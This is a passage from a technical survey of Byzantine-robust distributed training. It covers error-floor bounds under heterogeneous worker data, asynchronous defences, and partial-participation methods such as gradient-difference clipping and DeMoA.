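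The server receives the same reports in both scenarios, so it cannot return a different model for each. The best compromise is 0.05, where the squared gradient is 0.0025 in both scenarios. In general, a share δ of the workers has, or pretends to have, the loss μx²/2 − (ζ/√δ)·x, while the others have μx²/2. The scenarios' best models are ζ√δ/μ apart, so whatever model the server returns, the squared gradient is δζ²/4 or more in at least one scenario. More training does not help, because the reports remain the same in both scenarios.

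The theorem is about synchronous workers, but it also limits asynchronous methods, since workers that happen to report at the same speed are a special case of asynchronous workers. The argument fails if the server has representative data of its own, because the server could then check whether the unusual loss is part of the true objective.

The same reasoning gives a much higher floor if the only known limit is on the Byzantine share of updates. In the two-group example, a limit of 10% allows all five slow workers to be Byzantine. The best model is 0 if they are and 0.5 if they are not. The best compromise is 0.25, with a squared gradient of 0.0625, or ζ²/4. This floor has no factor of δ because the slow workers make up half of all workers, however few updates they send.

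Momentum cannot remove this floor. It averages out sampling noise, which changes with every gradient, but the differences between the workers' data remain. With momentum and a robust aggregator, Karimireddy and colleagues proved a synchronous bound of order

cδζ² + σ·√((LΔ/T)·(cδ + 1/n)) + LΔ/T

The first term matches the lower bound up to the aggregator's constant c. The accelerated method in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) also leaves a constant error, so faster optimisation does not remove it.

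Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, tested two sources of error separately, noisy gradients and differences in workers' data, using handwritten digits, 17 workers and no attacks. With similar data and one image per gradient, momentum brought the robust rules' performance close to that of an ideal server that averages only the honest workers' updates. With very different data and 64 images per gradient, momentum made almost no difference, and the gap to the ideal server remained.

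Their theory allows the spread of the honest gradients to grow with the true gradient, up to ζ² + B²‖∇f(x)‖². The floor is then of order

κ*·ζ²/(1 − κ*·B²)

where κ* is the aggregator's robustness coefficient, the ratio defined by Bareilles and colleagues. With 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, κ* is at least 4/9, so the bound requires B² below 2.25. Ruan and colleagues proved a matching lower bound by constructing a bad aggregator for each value of κ*. Their analysis therefore cannot be improved for all rules with that coefficient, but a particular rule may do better.

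The floor disappears if ζ = 0 in this condition, which means that one model is a stationary point for every honest worker's loss. Large neural networks can come close to this when they have enough parameters to fit everyone's data. The honest gradients then become more similar during training, which limits what an attacker can do. Karimireddy and colleagues proved full convergence in this case for B² < 1/(60cδ). In the two-group example, ζ > 0 because no single model is best for both groups.

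### What do the asynchronous theorems assume?

The theorems for the newer asynchronous methods rely on assumptions that exclude this problem. Dahan and Levy assume that all honest workers draw from one distribution, and Otsuka and colleagues assume the same for Throttle. Paul and colleagues assume a common loss for FAR-SIGN.

The first theorem for BASGD allows honest workers' average gradients to differ from the true gradient by up to κ. In the two-group example κ is 0.5, so the bound has to allow for a model that serves only one group. The bound's floor has a κ term that is not multiplied by the share of Byzantine workers, so it remains even if every worker is honest. The synchronous floor vanishes when δ = 0.

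No theorem from 2025 or 2026 appears to establish a floor of order δζ² when workers are asynchronous and some are Byzantine. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) allows different data and unlimited message delays, but its Byzantine machines are the aggregators that replace the server, and its workers can only crash. The protocol deals with speed bias by reproducing the result of synchronous training. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (2021), by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, handles different data, asynchrony and Byzantine machines together in a network without a server, but Karimireddy and colleagues note that it gives no convergence rate.

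Experiments suggest that the gap matters in practice. Several asynchronous defences handled mild differences between workers' data on Fashion-MNIST, but became much less accurate when Gao and colleagues increased those differences.

### Workers that appear only now and then

The closest results with a floor proportional to δ concern partial participation, where the server selects only some workers for each synchronous round. As in a flood, Byzantine workers can then form a majority of those taking part. If five of 25 workers are Byzantine and the server selects each worker with probability 10%, the Byzantine workers outnumber the honest ones in about 7% of rounds, and a single such round can ruin the model.

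In *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) limit the damage by clipping differences between gradients. The server keeps an estimate g of the gradient. In most rounds, a few randomly chosen workers compute how much their gradient has changed since the previous model. The server clips each change to a length of at most 2L‖x_new − x_old‖, where L is the smoothness constant, then aggregates the changes robustly and adds the result to g. Smoothness ensures that an honest change is at most half that long, so clipping doesn't alter it. If the step size η satisfies ηL = 0.01, a Byzantine majority among the chosen workers can change g by at most 2% of its length in one such round, provided that the aggregator's output is never longer than its longest input.

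Occasionally, with probability p_full, the server recomputes g from scratch, using exact gradients that a larger group of workers computes over all their data. This group needs more than 2f members to guarantee an honest majority, so the method still needs a quorum.

The theorem assumes that the loss on every data point is smooth and that the honest gradients satisfy the limit ζ². With large enough groups in the full rounds, the expected squared gradient norm after K rounds is at most a term of order 1/K plus a floor of order cδζ²/p_full. If one round in ten is full, the floor is ten times the usual cδζ².

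Malinovsky and colleagues tested the method on a convex classification problem with 15 honest and five Byzantine workers, all holding the same data. The server chose 20% of the workers each round. The Byzantine workers behaved honestly until they were a majority of those chosen, then pushed the model back towards its starting point. Training made no lasting progress without clipping, but converged to the exact solution with it. Building up the gradient estimate from differences does not work well for neural networks, so the paper combines clipping with ordinary momentum instead. This version withstood the same attack when each worker held different handwritten-digit data, but it has no convergence proof.

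Malinovsky and colleagues' method does not address most of the difficulties of asynchronous training. The server chooses which workers take part, and they all reply with gradients of the current model, so no gradients are stale and no worker can gain influence by reporting often. Malinovsky and colleagues leave arbitrary participation to future work.

### Storing the momentum of absent workers

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) instead presents a method, DeMoA, that prevents Byzantine majorities from forming. DeMoA stores a momentum vector for every worker and applies the robust aggregator to all n vectors in each round, including those of absent workers. The Byzantine share of the inputs is therefore always δ, even if the server picks only Byzantine workers.

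The server picks each worker with probability p. The momentum of a chosen worker with gradient g becomes

m ← (1 − αp)·m + α·g

and that of an absent worker becomes (1 − αp)·m. On average over the random choice, this is ordinary momentum in which the new gradient has weight αp. With α = 0.9 and p = 0.1, a worker's vector shrinks to 39% of its length after ten rounds of absence. Leaving the stored vectors unchanged would give the same average but more variance, because chance would then also decide how quickly each worker's old momentum fades.

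The theorem assumes that the average loss is smooth, gradient noise has variance at most σ², and the spread of honest gradients is at most ζ² + B²‖∇f(x)‖². The error floor is of order cδζ², regardless of the participation rate p. The main noise terms shrink as 1/√(pT), so 10% participation requires ten times as many rounds as full participation to reduce them to the same level. Since each round uses a tenth of the workers, the total number of gradients computed is about the same.

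The share of Byzantine workers must satisfy

δ < 1/(60c·(B² + α(1−p)))

as well as δ < 1/2. For B = 0, α = 1, c = 10 and very rare participation, this allows only one Byzantine worker in 600. Otsuka and colleagues call the condition mild because the limit does not fall to zero with p. In long runs with noisy gradients the theorem uses a smaller α, which relaxes the limit if B = 0.

The experiments with DeMoA used five Byzantine workers out of 25, a much larger share than one in 600. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a participation rate of 10%, and a small network on handwritten digits with a rate of 50%. With centred clipping, DeMoA had the highest final accuracy in most of the tests, which covered five attacks and both equal and unequal data. Methods that aggregated only the current round's vectors collapsed during the first pass through the CIFAR-10 data. The momentum version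 of Malinovsky and colleagues' method was less accurate than DeMoA, and its results on unequal data varied widely between runs. DeMoA did poorly with some other aggregators.

DeMoA uses old information, as an asynchronous server would, but its delays come from the server's random choices. They average 1/p rounds for every worker, and no worker can influence them. If workers set their own pace, the formula for m would reintroduce the speed bias. A worker that reports nine times as often as another adds nine times as many gradients to its momentum, while both vectors decay at the same rate, so its vector is about nine times as long for gradients of the same size. In the two-group example, even a plain mean of the stored vectors would lead the model back to 0.1.
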